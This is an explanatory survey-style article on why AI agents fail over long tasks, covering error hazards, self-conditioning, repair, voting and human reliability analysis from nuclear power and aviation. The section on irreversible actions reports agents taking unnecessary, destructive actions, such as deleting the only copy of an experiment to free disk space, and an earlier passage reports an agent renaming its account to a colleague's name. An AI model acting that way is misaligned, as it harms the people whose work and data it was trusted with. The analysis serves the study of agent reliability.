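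Repeated runs can help test whether the hazard is constant. If it is, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a two-hour task of the same difficulty per minute, because both involve two hours of the same risk. If the hazard rises during a task, the second hour of the long task is riskier than the first, so two successes at the short task are more likely. A constant hazard predicts that the 50% horizon for four successes in a row will be four times shorter than for one success. Zhao cites fits by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría in which it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, which suggests a rising hazard.

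Zhao's own estimates also suggest a rising hazard, though with less certainty than the headline result implies. On METR's original data, the hazard was clearly rising for all five leading models, even when Zhao compared only runs launched at different times to guard against faults that affect a whole batch. On the enlarged suite, it was clearly rising for three of the five models with enough such runs. When Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed with actual people, the result for the leading models disappeared, and none of the ten models could be distinguished from a constant hazard. No model showed a clearly falling hazard in any of the main analyses.

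These estimates assume that runs of the same task are independent and that the spread of difficulty is the same at every length. Treating them as evidence about what happens during a run also requires assuming that a two-hour task behaves like the first two hours of a longer one. If it doesn't, a "rising hazard" may mean only that difficulty for agents grows faster than the time people need to complete the tasks. METR's data never include the same task at two lengths, so they cannot show whether agents go wrong more often the longer they work or whether the long tasks were harder from the start. An experimenter could test this by cutting one task off at several points and running each version many times.

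## Do errors within a run make further errors more likely?

It is easiest to test whether agents make errors more often the longer they work by using a task that stays about equally hard throughout. Sinha and colleagues designed one in which a model keeps a running total. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of many five-letter words. On every turn it gets one word, looks up the number, adds it to the total and reports the result. Because the model is given both the plan (the words) and the knowledge it needs (the dictionary), it can fail only in execution.

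The researchers tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had them answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Larger models then lasted far longer, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A model with a constant error rate would have to get at least 4.5% of turns wrong to do that badly, so accuracy probably dropped soon after the almost perfect first turn. Earlier errors cannot explain that drop, because this measure only covers turns up to the first mistake. Part of the explanation may be that the total starts at zero, so the first turn requires no real addition.

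### Planting errors in the history

To isolate the effect of past mistakes, Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so one mistake did not automatically make every later turn count as wrong.

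Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that length alone lowers accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the researchers planted more errors in the history, an effect they call self-conditioning. They suggest this happens because models learn in training to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and after a history full of mistakes, that may be another mistake.

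Larger models still showed self-conditioning, the tendency to make more errors after earlier ones. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but less accurate when it contained planted errors. Reasoning before answering removed self-conditioning in Qwen3 models, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. It also let models do far more in a single turn. None of the models tested could reliably add more than about six numbers at once without reasoning, whereas GPT-5 with reasoning could add 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, or roughly one error in 10,000 additions by the horizon formula.

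Reasoning does not protect models from earlier errors on every kind of task. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models a problem with one or two incorrect solutions, told them to check each solution, and asked for a new one. One incorrect solution lowered average accuracy on four sets of competition mathematics problems by 33 percentage points for GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, 16 for Qwen3-32B, about three for GPT-5, and about two for Gemini 3 Pro. On most tests, telling the models that the solution was wrong did not restore their accuracy. The researchers also compared the structure of solutions to the puzzle Game of 24 and found that the new solutions resembled the incorrect ones.

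The two results are compatible. In the running-sum task, the Qwen3 models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, so errors in those answers were unlikely to mislead them. Cheng and colleagues' models, however, had to read the faulty work. An agent repairing a program usually has to do the same, because the code it is working on includes its earlier edits.

An error can also persist without causing any new ones. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process a ledger one record at a time and number each line. After about 100 steps, Serval secretly raised one of the model's line numbers by 10. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. Each later step correctly added one, so the running-sum experiment's scoring rule would have marked it right even though the line number was wrong. When Serval repeated the true count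 before each message, the model returned to it within two steps.

### Errors in realistic tasks

In real work, agents make both inherited and new errors, which are hard to tell apart. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, collected 2,518 runs on software repairs, computer terminal tasks and biological data analysis. For the software and terminal tasks, they used human-checked labels that mark each step as right or wrong. A step is wrong if the decision was mistaken given the evidence available at the time and led away from any solution.

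| Kind of task | Next step wrong after a correct step | Next step wrong after a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Computer terminal | 5.3% | 58.1% |

The jump is large, but it doesn't show that errors cause further errors. Suppose no error influences any other, and an agent gets 1% of steps wrong in nine runs out of ten and 50% wrong in the tenth, perhaps because that task is beyond it. The agent would then get 3.6% of steps wrong after a correct step and 43% wrong after an incorrect one, almost the same as the real software figures. The numbers in the table could come from self-conditioning, from a few runs with high error rates throughout, or from both.

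*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) reduced this problem by comparing runs of the same model on the same task. The data came from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 office and technical tasks three times. Lee defined a task's usual path as the set of tools that appeared in more than half of successful runs, leaving out runs by related models. When a model succeeded on some attempts at a task and failed on others, the successful runs stayed closer to this path. A call to a tool off the path raised by 22.7 percentage points the chance that the next call would also be off the path, more than doubling the usual rate.

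This is better evidence of dependence within a run, but it still doesn't prove that mistakes make further mistakes more likely. A tool off the usual path may be a sensible alternative rather than a mistake, and an agent that starts using one will often need it several times in a row.

Rahman and colleagues found that, after a first decisive mistake, agents went on to solve the task in only 30.5% of runs. In 38.5% of these runs, the agents never acknowledged the mistake in their reasoning, according to the language models used as judges. When the mistake caused no visible failure, agents caught it in about one run in seven. Software agents overlooked their mistakes more often than terminal agents did but still solved 72% of the affected tasks, compared with 19% for terminal agents. The researchers attribute the difference to failing tests and error messages, which show a programmer what to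 fix.

Agents often have the evidence they need to notice their errors. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A single error can affect the rest of a run. In an earlier run that they describe, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

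### Does accuracy fall as a run goes on?

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models on four artificial tasks, such as updating account balances and following a hidden chain of links, in 10,664 runs. In the long runs, mean step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Accuracy was low partly because the models included Llama 3.2 1B, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, which were small or old by 2026. The decline could come largely from inherited errors. One wrong balance can make later balances wrong even if the agent does the remaining arithmetic correctly, and Mittal reports that accuracy never recovered after an error.

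Although accuracy fell within runs, the pⁿ curve fit the overall success rates best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. The only alternatives were a straight line and a sudden cliff, so a gently rising hazard would probably still have looked constant. Serval points out that a falling success curve alone is not evidence of a rising hazard.

Serval avoided the problem by scoring each part of the ledger task separately over 400 steps. The model never miscounted in 8,000 steps, and its error rates for adding numbers and copying codes stayed roughly level. But the hazard for recognising whether it had seen a record before rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards. Records repeated after 5 or 40 steps were no harder to recognise late in the run. The extra errors came from repeats 150 or 300 steps apart, which could occur only late, and from new records that the model mistook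 for old ones. At least part of the rise therefore came from the task getting harder, not from the model's earlier mistakes.

Accuracy can fall on longer tasks even when the history contains no errors. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on four-step tasks solved all of the four-step tasks, a quarter of the eight-step ones and none of the sixteen-step ones. When the researchers supplied the correct earlier steps, the model's accuracy after the fourth step was still only 69% on the eight-step tasks and 50% on the sixteen-step ones.

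Long tasks are also harder to learn. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (ICML 2026) kept the decision rules the same and changed only the number of actions needed. Longer tasks alone made training unstable, because agents struggled to find a solution by chance and it was hard to work out which actions had led to success. *h1* (2025) explains why solutions are hard to find, using the same arithmetic as the horizon formula. If training rewards only complete success, an agent with 95% per-step reliability earns a reward on a 100-step task about once in 170 attempts. It therefore gets little practice at the late stages of long tasks, which is another reason its hazard might rise there.

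In the conference study, combining several actions into one or dividing the goal into subgoals stabilised training. Models trained this way also performed better on longer versions of the tasks, so not all models fail as the 1.7-billion-parameter model did.

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, report that success falls faster with task length than a constant hazard predicts, and take this as a sign that errors are linked. They ran ten open models on 396 tasks, for 23,392 runs in total. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks and 22% of long ones. If the long tasks were four times as long, a constant hazard would predict 33% success on them. But by the study's own figures, the short tasks take people up to five minutes and the long ones 30 to 120, so the long ones are at least six times as long. A constant hazard would then predict 19% or less, so the model did slightly better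 than predicted.

The strongest models don't show the faster decline even with the fourfold assumption. Under that assumption, DeepSeek V3 should have dropped from 93% on short tasks to about 74% on long ones, but it scored 85%. Khanal and colleagues also report that GLM-4.5 Air failed before finishing the first subtask in 1% of short runs and 25% of very long ones. They interpret this too as a sign that errors are linked, but failures this early suggest that the longer tasks were harder from the start.

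### How a rising hazard can look like a falling one

The hazard can rise within every run even though it falls across METR's tasks, because some of those tasks are easy and others are hard. In the earlier example, an agent's 50% horizon was eight hours on half the tasks and 30 minutes on the other half. Now suppose that within every task the hazard grows by 23% each time the length completed doubles.

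| Human task time | Success on all tasks | Constant hazard matched at 30 min |
|---|---|---|
| 30 min | 74% | 74% |
| 1 h | 57% | 55% |
| 2 h | 45% | 30% |
| 4 h | 38% | 9% |
| 8 h | 25% | 0.8% |

Success on long tasks is still far higher than a constant hazard predicts, although the agent gets less reliable during every run. As before, nearly all of these successes come from the easy half.

Mittal's projections seem to show the same effect. With the study's mean per-step reliability of 0.61, the pⁿ formula gives a 2% chance of completing eight steps and almost no chance of completing 100. Mittal projects 42% for eight steps and 24% for 100. These figures make sense only as averages over many combinations of model and task, with the reliable ones accounting for almost all the success at 100 steps.

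Self-conditioning also affects end-to-end success less than one would expect from the step-level figures. If one mistake ruins a task, success depends only on the chance of making a first mistake, which self-conditioning cannot affect. Self-conditioning lowers the success rate only in tasks where the agent could have repaired the first mistake, because it makes the repair less likely to succeed.

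### Runs that stay sound and runs that derail

When one error makes another more likely, errors cluster in fewer runs, so more runs contain no errors than if errors were independent. If the software-repair rates in the earlier table applied to every step, 4.8% of all steps would be wrong and 39% of 30-step runs would contain no errors. With independent errors at the same average rate, only 23% would.

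Experiments suggest a split between runs that stay sound and runs that derail. In Serval's ledger task, Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, tended to either keep a run sound or fail it thoroughly. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), agents that chose one step at a time rarely recovered from an early wrong turn, but agents that looked several steps ahead did. Khanal and colleagues found "meltdowns", in which an agent's choice of tools suddenly becomes disorderly, in up to 19% of runs by the strongest models. They also report that the strongest models' results vary about two and a half times as much on longer tasks as on shorter ones. This is little further evidence of a split, because a fall in success from 94% to 83% is enough to produce most of the increase.

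An agent often does reasonable work on top of a mistake, so a derailed run may not look chaotic. In Rahman and colleagues' software runs, the step right after an error was correct about 60% of the time, and roughly 84% of failed software and terminal runs ended on a step that looked correct. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) gives the example of an early query that is missing a filter, which can silently distort everything that later steps build on the result.

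Studies disagree about when runs go wrong. Wang and colleagues traced failures to an error that typically occurred 18% of the way through a run. In Lee's data, the tools agents used did not distinguish successful runs from failed ones in the first half, and did so clearly only towards the end. However, Wang and colleagues studied only failures, some of them probably on tasks the agents could never have done, whereas Lee compared runs only where the same model had both succeeded and failed. Rahman and colleagues found no single decisive mistake in about 43% of failed runs.

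### Do the results hold for late-2026 models?

Most of this evidence comes from models that are old by late-2026 standards. The cleanest experiments, which planted errors in a model's own history, used artificial tasks and open models such as Qwen3. Rahman and colleagues' software and terminal runs are more realistic but used 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had only small losses in Cheng and colleagues' tests, which suggests that stronger models are less affected by bad context. But those tests used other models' mistakes on self-contained mathematics problems, so they provide little evidence about an agent's own errors on a long project.

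Newer models still succeed less often on longer tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write programs that simulate three-dimensional scenes. On one of its tests, the scores of Anthropic's Fable 5.1, working through the Claude Code scaffold, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fell to about a fifth of their short-task level by 13 steps. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less when it worked through another scaffold, Codex CLI. The benchmark doesn't separate the effect of earlier errors from the difficulty of longer scenes, and none of the studies described here has planted errors in the history of a late-2026 model. There is also no accepted way to extrapolate from the older results. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

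## How do checking, repair and voting change the calculation?

The pⁿ formula assumes that an agent can't recover from a mistake. Yann LeCun made the same assumption about language models in March 2023, at the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness debate *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?* A typical language model writes one token at a time, and each token has some probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. If these errors are independent and permanent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1%, this probability falls below one half after about 70 tokens, or two or three sentences. LeCun concluded that these models were doomed because training can lower e but not to zero.

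LeCun knew that the argument was idealised. In a 2024 interview, he called independence "a very strong assumption" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). But he repeated the formula at a seminar in September 2025, where his slide called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)" (PPC Land, *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*). In April 2026 he still saw the approach as essentially a dead end (Brown University, 2026).

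LeCun's formula makes the same assumptions as pⁿ, most importantly that no error is ever repaired. Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the algebra is sound but would not describe real systems that recover from errors. When errors are permanent, lengthening a text can only lower its chance of being correct, however the errors are distributed, but if the model can repair them, that chance can rise again as the text goes on. The writer Gwern made this point in a comment on the essay *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*. A model that reasons in writing can put down a wrong answer, revise it and end with the right one.

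The essay also quotes a defender of LeCun, who argued that a model trained only to imitate text sees few examples of its own mistakes followed by corrections, and doubted that anyone could ever collect enough. The essay replies that a model only needs to learn to correct small deviations before they grow. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, also exposes it to its mistakes without anyone having to write them out.

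In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) challenge the assumption of a constant error rate instead. They cite evidence that only about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depend heavily on distant context, and argue that the rest rarely go wrong. If errors occurred only on those 9%, the horizon would be 11 times longer, but success would still decline exponentially with length. They get a slower decline by assuming, without having measured it, that the number of these context-dependent tokens grows more slowly than the text.

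### How repair lengthens the horizon

Suppose an agent, or a separate checker, catches and fixes a fraction r of errors before later steps depend on them. The effective error rate is then

(1 − p)(1 − r)

and this replaces 1 − p in the horizon formula. With 99% per-step reliability and no repair, an agent has a 50% horizon of 69 steps. If it repairs 90% of its errors, the horizon is 693 steps, although the model is no better at any single step. Repairing 99% of them gives 6,931. Halving the share of errors that slip through is worth exactly as much as halving the rate at which the model makes them.

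In real agents, r seems to be large enough to be useful on some kinds of work and small on others. Rahman and colleagues found recovery rates of 72% on software tasks and 19% on terminal tasks. If r equalled these rates, the horizon would be 3.6 times as long on software tasks and 1.2 times as long on terminal tasks. The true values of r may be somewhat higher, since an agent can repair its first mistake and then fail because of another.

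*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separates repair into detecting that something is wrong, locating the error and correcting it. An agent that succeeds at each stage 90% of the time repairs only 73% of its errors, which lengthens the horizon 3.7-fold, compared with tenfold if it repaired 90%. The same paper proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors, which they find harder to correct. If so, the share of errors repaired (r) could fall as per-step reliability (p) rises. Suppose a new model raises p from 99% to 99.9%, but r drops from 90% to 50%. Its horizon would only double, whereas it would grow tenfold if r stayed at 90%.

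A checker can also cause errors by flagging correct steps. Suppose it catches 90% of a 99% reliable agent's errors but also flags 5% of the correct steps, and the agent gets one in 20 of those wrong when it reworks them. These unnecessary repairs introduce more errors than the checker misses, and they cut the horizon from 693 steps to about 200.

### When errors spread faster than repairs

In a real program or report, an agent may fix an error some time after making it, or may build on it first. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) uses a simple recurrence in which earlier errors raise the chance of failure at every later step. If the chance of failure starts at 0.1% and grows by 1% of its value per step, it reaches 0.27% by step 100 and 2% by step 300. The researchers offer the recurrence as a qualitative approximation and have not fitted it to data.

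Their recurrence includes no repair, so any tendency of errors to breed makes a run steadily worse. Adding repair creates a threshold. Let each uncorrected error cause b new ones per step on average, and let the agent fix it with probability f per step. If E is the expected number of uncorrected errors in the work, then

E after the next step = (1 + b − f) × E + (1 − p)

When f is greater than b, E settles at (1 − p)/(f − b). When b is greater, E grows exponentially.

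Suppose an agent has 99.9% per-step reliability and a 20% chance at each step of fixing each error in its work. If each uncorrected error causes 0.19 new ones per step, the average number of errors levels off at 0.1. If each causes 0.21, the average passes 2,000 after 1,000 steps. After only 100 steps, the averages are 0.06 and 0.17, so a short test could easily miss the difference.

On the safe side of the threshold, the chance that the work is sound stops falling with length, which never happens in the pⁿ model. In the first case, at least 90% of runs are free of errors at any given moment, whether they are 1,000 steps long or a million. Without repair, the same agent would complete 1,000 steps without an error 37% of the time and a million practically never. Near the threshold, a small gain in repair can therefore make a very large difference. The agent whose errors each cause 0.21 new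 ones per step would become reliable if its chance of fixing them rose from 20% to 22%.

It is hard to tell whether real agents are above or below the threshold. An error causes b/f others on average before the agent fixes it, so the threshold is b/f = 1. Rahman and colleagues had language models sort the errors in failed software and terminal runs into new errors and consequences of earlier ones. Consequences made up 42% of errors in the first third of a run and 61% in the last third. If the runs had reached a steady state by the last third, each error was causing about 0.6 others, which is below the threshold. But the number of errors may still have been growing, and an average of 0.6 could include some runs that were well above one.

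### A million steps without an error

An agent can also prevent errors by doing each step several times and comparing the answers. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, models that wrote out the whole solution did well with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

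Meyerson and colleagues used a fresh model call for every move. The prompt contained a strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. The system repeated the call until one answer had k more votes than any other, then went on to the next move. Because each prompt contained so little history, earlier mistakes could not pile up in the model's context.

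The value of k has a very large effect. Assume the worst case, in which all wrong votes agree on the same wrong answer. Any sequence of votes that puts the right answer k ahead has a mirror image that puts the wrong one k ahead, and the mirror image is less likely by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ. The vote therefore picks the right answer with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ), and the chance of getting all n steps right is

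P = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ⁿ

The table applies this to a model that gets 99% of single answers right.

| Required lead (k) | Average calls per step | 50% horizon | Success on a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 | 69 steps | practically zero |
| 2 | 2.0 | 6,800 steps | practically zero |
| 3 | 3.1 | 670,000 steps | 36% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 67 million steps | 99% |

Requiring a lead of one more vote makes the horizon 99 times longer and adds about one call per step. Voting also increases the gain from improving the model. With a k of 4, halving the model's error rate makes the horizon about 16 times longer, compared with twice as long without voting.

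For the full run the researchers chose GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering, because they calculated it would be the cheapest commercial model for the job. About one in a thousand of its answers was wrong, and a k of 3 was enough for a 95% chance of success. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

Step size mattered as much as voting. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves at 99% reliability per move, only about one answer in 23,000 would be completely right, and two answers would almost never match. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

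### Where voting fails

The formula assumes that each vote has an independent chance of being wrong. This was nearly true in the puzzle. When the researchers sampled 10,000 moves twice, the model got none of them wrong both times. Even so, one of the million moves took 18 rounds of voting. The system also discarded badly formatted answers and answers longer than 750 tokens, because these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Without this filter, the first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent.

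The assumption fails badly on Checkers Jumping, a harder puzzle in which two blocks of n pieces swap places along a line in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026), the models were almost perfect on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few. Voting makes the models less reliable on those few moves. If a model is right 40% of the time and its wrong answers agree, requiring a lead of four votes reduces its chance of success to 16%.

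With voting, GPT-5.2 completed the 224-move version of the puzzle in every run, the 255-move version in none, and the 288-move version in 96% of runs. The 255-move version failed despite being shorter than the 288-move version because it contained moves that the model consistently got wrong, and one such move is enough to stop a run.

Pushkin and Abbé got the model past many of these moves by having it plan eight moves ahead whenever its votes disagreed, then pooling predictions from neighbouring positions. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from zero to 100% on the 255-move version and from zero to 80% on a 323-move version. Different models also struggled with largely different moves, so votes from a mix of models might be more independent. Mixing models would help less when they all lack the same knowledge. Arbuzov and colleagues point out that voting can correct slips in reasoning but not missing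 facts, and that nobody has a rule for predicting which kind of error to expect.

The million-step result also depends on how neatly the Towers of Hanoi divides into steps. A few numbers describe the position completely, every move has one right answer, and votes can be counted by checking whether answers are identical. Two good programmers asked for the same function will rarely write the same code, so voting on their work would require some way to judge whether two versions are equivalent.

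The model's prompt also contained the winning strategy. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle, and say they were testing execution, not insight. In preliminary experiments, they had models divide up large multiplications themselves, with promising results, but they leave open whether important real tasks can be split finely enough. The puzzle experiment shows that an unreliable model can carry out a very long procedure that is already known, but it is much weaker evidence about projects where most of the work is figuring out the steps.

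### Checking and recovery in ordinary work

Agents in ordinary work therefore rely more on tests and on verifiers, models that judge the work of other models. A test brings in new information, whereas a model rereading its own reasoning may repeat its error. Chen and colleagues conclude from the literature that self-correction without outside feedback does not reliably improve reasoning.

Rahman and colleagues tested six large general-purpose models as verifiers on about 300 failed and 300 correct software runs. GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the failed runs but also, by the study's figures, about 55% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 17% of the correct runs, but it caught only 32% of the failed ones. Locating the error was even harder, and the best model identified the first mistake in 27% of failed software runs and 32% of failed terminal runs. A verifier this inaccurate would trigger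 many unnecessary repairs and often send the agent to the wrong step.

Scout, a specialised verifier with only 4 billion parameters, did better. The researchers trained it on runs with every step labelled right or wrong, then had it choose the best of several attempts at each task.

| Benchmark | Success of a single attempt | Success when Scout chose | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (terminal tasks) | 81.8% | 90.2% | 46% |
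| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 75.6% | 78.0% | 10% |
| BixBench (biological data analysis) | 50.1% | 53.2% | 6% |

The gain on terminal tasks is substantial. Most of Scout's training data came from such tasks, and it had five attempts per task to choose from, compared with about three in software repair. Scout chose among finished runs and repaired none of them, so the test did not measure how much longer a single run could last if a verifier interrupted it at the first mistake. Rahman and colleagues propose that use but have not yet tested it.

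An agent can notice an error and still fail to fix it. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs. In 31% of them, an agent or tool flagged a problem, but no response removed the error. The sample understates how often repair works, because a successfully repaired run would probably not have failed. The researchers also estimate that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

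### Actions that cannot be undone

Some errors cannot be repaired once the agent acts. If an agent's per-step reliability is 99% and 1% of its errors are irreversible, its 50% horizon cannot exceed about 6,900 steps, even if it repairs every other error. Irreversible errors also restore the exponential decline in success rate for an agent that fixes its other errors faster than they spread. A check can prevent irreversible errors only if it comes before the action, as the votes did in the Towers of Hanoi.

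Restoring a saved copy of the agent does not reverse what it has done elsewhere. If the agent that renamed its chat account "Alex Turner" had been restarted, the account would still have had the wrong name. According to Wang and colleagues, an agent restored by current software can even repeat actions it had already completed, including payments.

Rahman and colleagues looked for unsafe actions in all their runs, including those that had passed, and found 65. None was necessary for the task, three quarters were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent acknowledged no risk. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark scored the run as a success. A simple text search for dangerous patterns, which could be used to screen commands before they run, missed 77% of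 the unsafe actions.

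## What does human reliability analysis in nuclear power and aviation add?

Like an AI agent, a human operator in nuclear power or aviation can make a mistake at any step of a long procedure. A colleague may or may not notice, and some mistakes can't be undone. Engineers use human reliability analysis (HRA) to estimate how likely people are to fail in such procedures, and to include human error in the same risk calculations as broken pumps and stuck valves. Unlike the pⁿ formula, HRA methods let error rates vary with conditions and let one failure make the next more likely.

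### Event trees and recovery

The best-known early method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and a colleague developed at Sandia National Laboratories and Swain named in 1962. Swain and Guttmann adapted it to reactor operators in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980). The analyst defines a failure, such as a safety system that doesn't deliver water, and lists the human actions that could cause it. Each action gets a basic error probability, which is the chance of getting it wrong when no other action influences it. The handbook's general figure for omitting a step or doing it wrong is 0.3%. The analyst then draws an event tree in which each action branches into a correct and an incorrect outcome. To get the probability of the failure, the analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path and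 adds up the paths that end in failure.

THERP also gives credit for recovery. For each action, the analyst estimates the chance of an error, the chance that nobody corrects it in time, and the chance that an uncorrected error does any harm. In the notation used for agents, with c for the share of uncorrected errors that matter, the rate of harmful errors per step is

(1 − p)(1 − r)c

If only one in five of the uncorrected errors does any harm, the 50% horizon is five times as long.

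One of the handbook's examples shows how a single early mistake can spread. A technician sets up test equipment and uses it to calibrate three safety instruments. The setup is wrong 1% of the time, and half of these faults are large. The technician can become suspicious and catch the fault when one instrument after another seems to need adjusting.

| Fault in the setup | Adjusts the first without suspicion | Adjusts the second too | Adjusts the third too | Chance that all three end up wrong |
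|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100% | 10% | 100% | 0.05% |
| Large | 10% | 1% | 100% | 0.0005% |

All three instruments end up wrong about once in 2,000 calibrations. If each had an independent 1% chance of error, that would happen once in a million. Almost all of the risk comes from small faults, because large ones produce results odd enough that a competent technician would stop. The agents that Rahman and colleagues studied also rarely caught mistakes that caused no visible failure.

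### Adjusting for conditions

The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which Jerry Williams proposed in 1985, is quicker. The analyst matches a task to one of nine generic types, each with a nominal error rate N, and then picks the conditions that make errors more likely from a list of 38. Each condition has a maximum multiplier m, and the analyst judges what proportion w of its full effect is present. The human error probability (HEP) is

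HEP = N × [1 + w₁(m₁ − 1)] × [1 + w₂(m₂ − 1)] × …

Unfamiliarity with a task multiplies the error rate by up to 17, and time pressure multiplies it by up to about 11. Suppose a task has a nominal error rate of 0.3%, and the operator is half as unfamiliar with it as in the worst case and faces a fifth of the maximum time pressure. The multipliers are then 9 and 3, which raise the estimated error rate to 8.1%.

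Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, compared these multipliers with 30 years of research. Only 180 of the some 25,000 papers and abstracts they went through met their criteria, which included usable error data. They left 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged, in some cases because they had found nothing new to contradict the original number. They raised the multiplier for displays and procedures with inconsistent meanings from 1.2 to 3. They also added distraction, with a maximum multiplier of 4, and found it a little surprising that the effect was so small.

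SPAR-H, a simpler method that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 2005, has only two nominal rates. Diagnosis, which means working out what is going on and what to do, fails 1% of the time, and action fails 0.1% of the time. The rate for action comes from simple slips, such as those people make when pressing a button or turning a dial. The analyst multiplies the nominal rate by factors for eight influences, including stress, complexity, training and the quality of the written procedures. If M is the product of these factors, then

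HEP = N × M

Three unfavourable factors of 5 would give a diagnosis an impossible 125% chance of failure. When at least three factors are unfavourable, analysts therefore use

HEP = N × M / [N × (M − 1) + 1]

which gives 56%. The second formula multiplies the odds of failure by M instead of the probability, so the result can never exceed 100%.

At the nominal rates, a diagnosis is ten times as likely to fail as an action. Without recovery, a procedure with 50 actions and five diagnoses therefore succeeds about 90% of the time, and the diagnoses contribute as much risk as the actions. Making the actions perfect would raise success only to 95%. Most of an AI agent's failures may likewise come from a few misjudgements, even if it almost never mistypes a command.

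### When one failure makes another likely

THERP's treatment of dependence is the part of HRA most relevant to agents that check each other. Swain and Guttmann give the example of two valves that an operator must reopen after maintenance. The system works if either is open, and the operator forgets a valve of this type 1% of the time. Because the valves are next to each other, an operator who forgets one is certain to forget the other, so the system fails 1% of the time, not the 0.01% that multiplying the two probabilities would give.

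Most cases fall between these extremes, and THERP divides them into five levels. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combine the handbook's five equations into one. If k is the basic error probability of the second action and d is the degree of dependence, then

P(second fails, given that the first failed) = d + (1 − d)k

The same weighting applies to a success that follows another success, with 1 − k in place of k. The table shows the results when every basic error probability is 1%.

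| Dependence | d | Second check fails if the first did | Both checks fail | Three steps all go right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1% | 0.01% | 97.0% |
| Low | 1/20 | 6% | 0.06% | 97.1% |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 15% | 0.15% | 97.3% |
| High | 1/2 | 50.5% | 0.5% | 98.0% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1% | 99.0% |

Dependence has opposite effects in the last two columns. It helps slightly when every step must go right, because the errors are concentrated in fewer runs. It does far more harm when one check is supposed to catch what another missed, because going from zero to high dependence makes it about 50 times more likely that both will fail.

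High dependence also limits how much a better checker helps. If each check's failure rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, independent checks fail together a hundred times less often. Under high dependence, they fail together only ten times less often, and all of that gain comes from the first check, because the second still misses half of the errors that get past the first.

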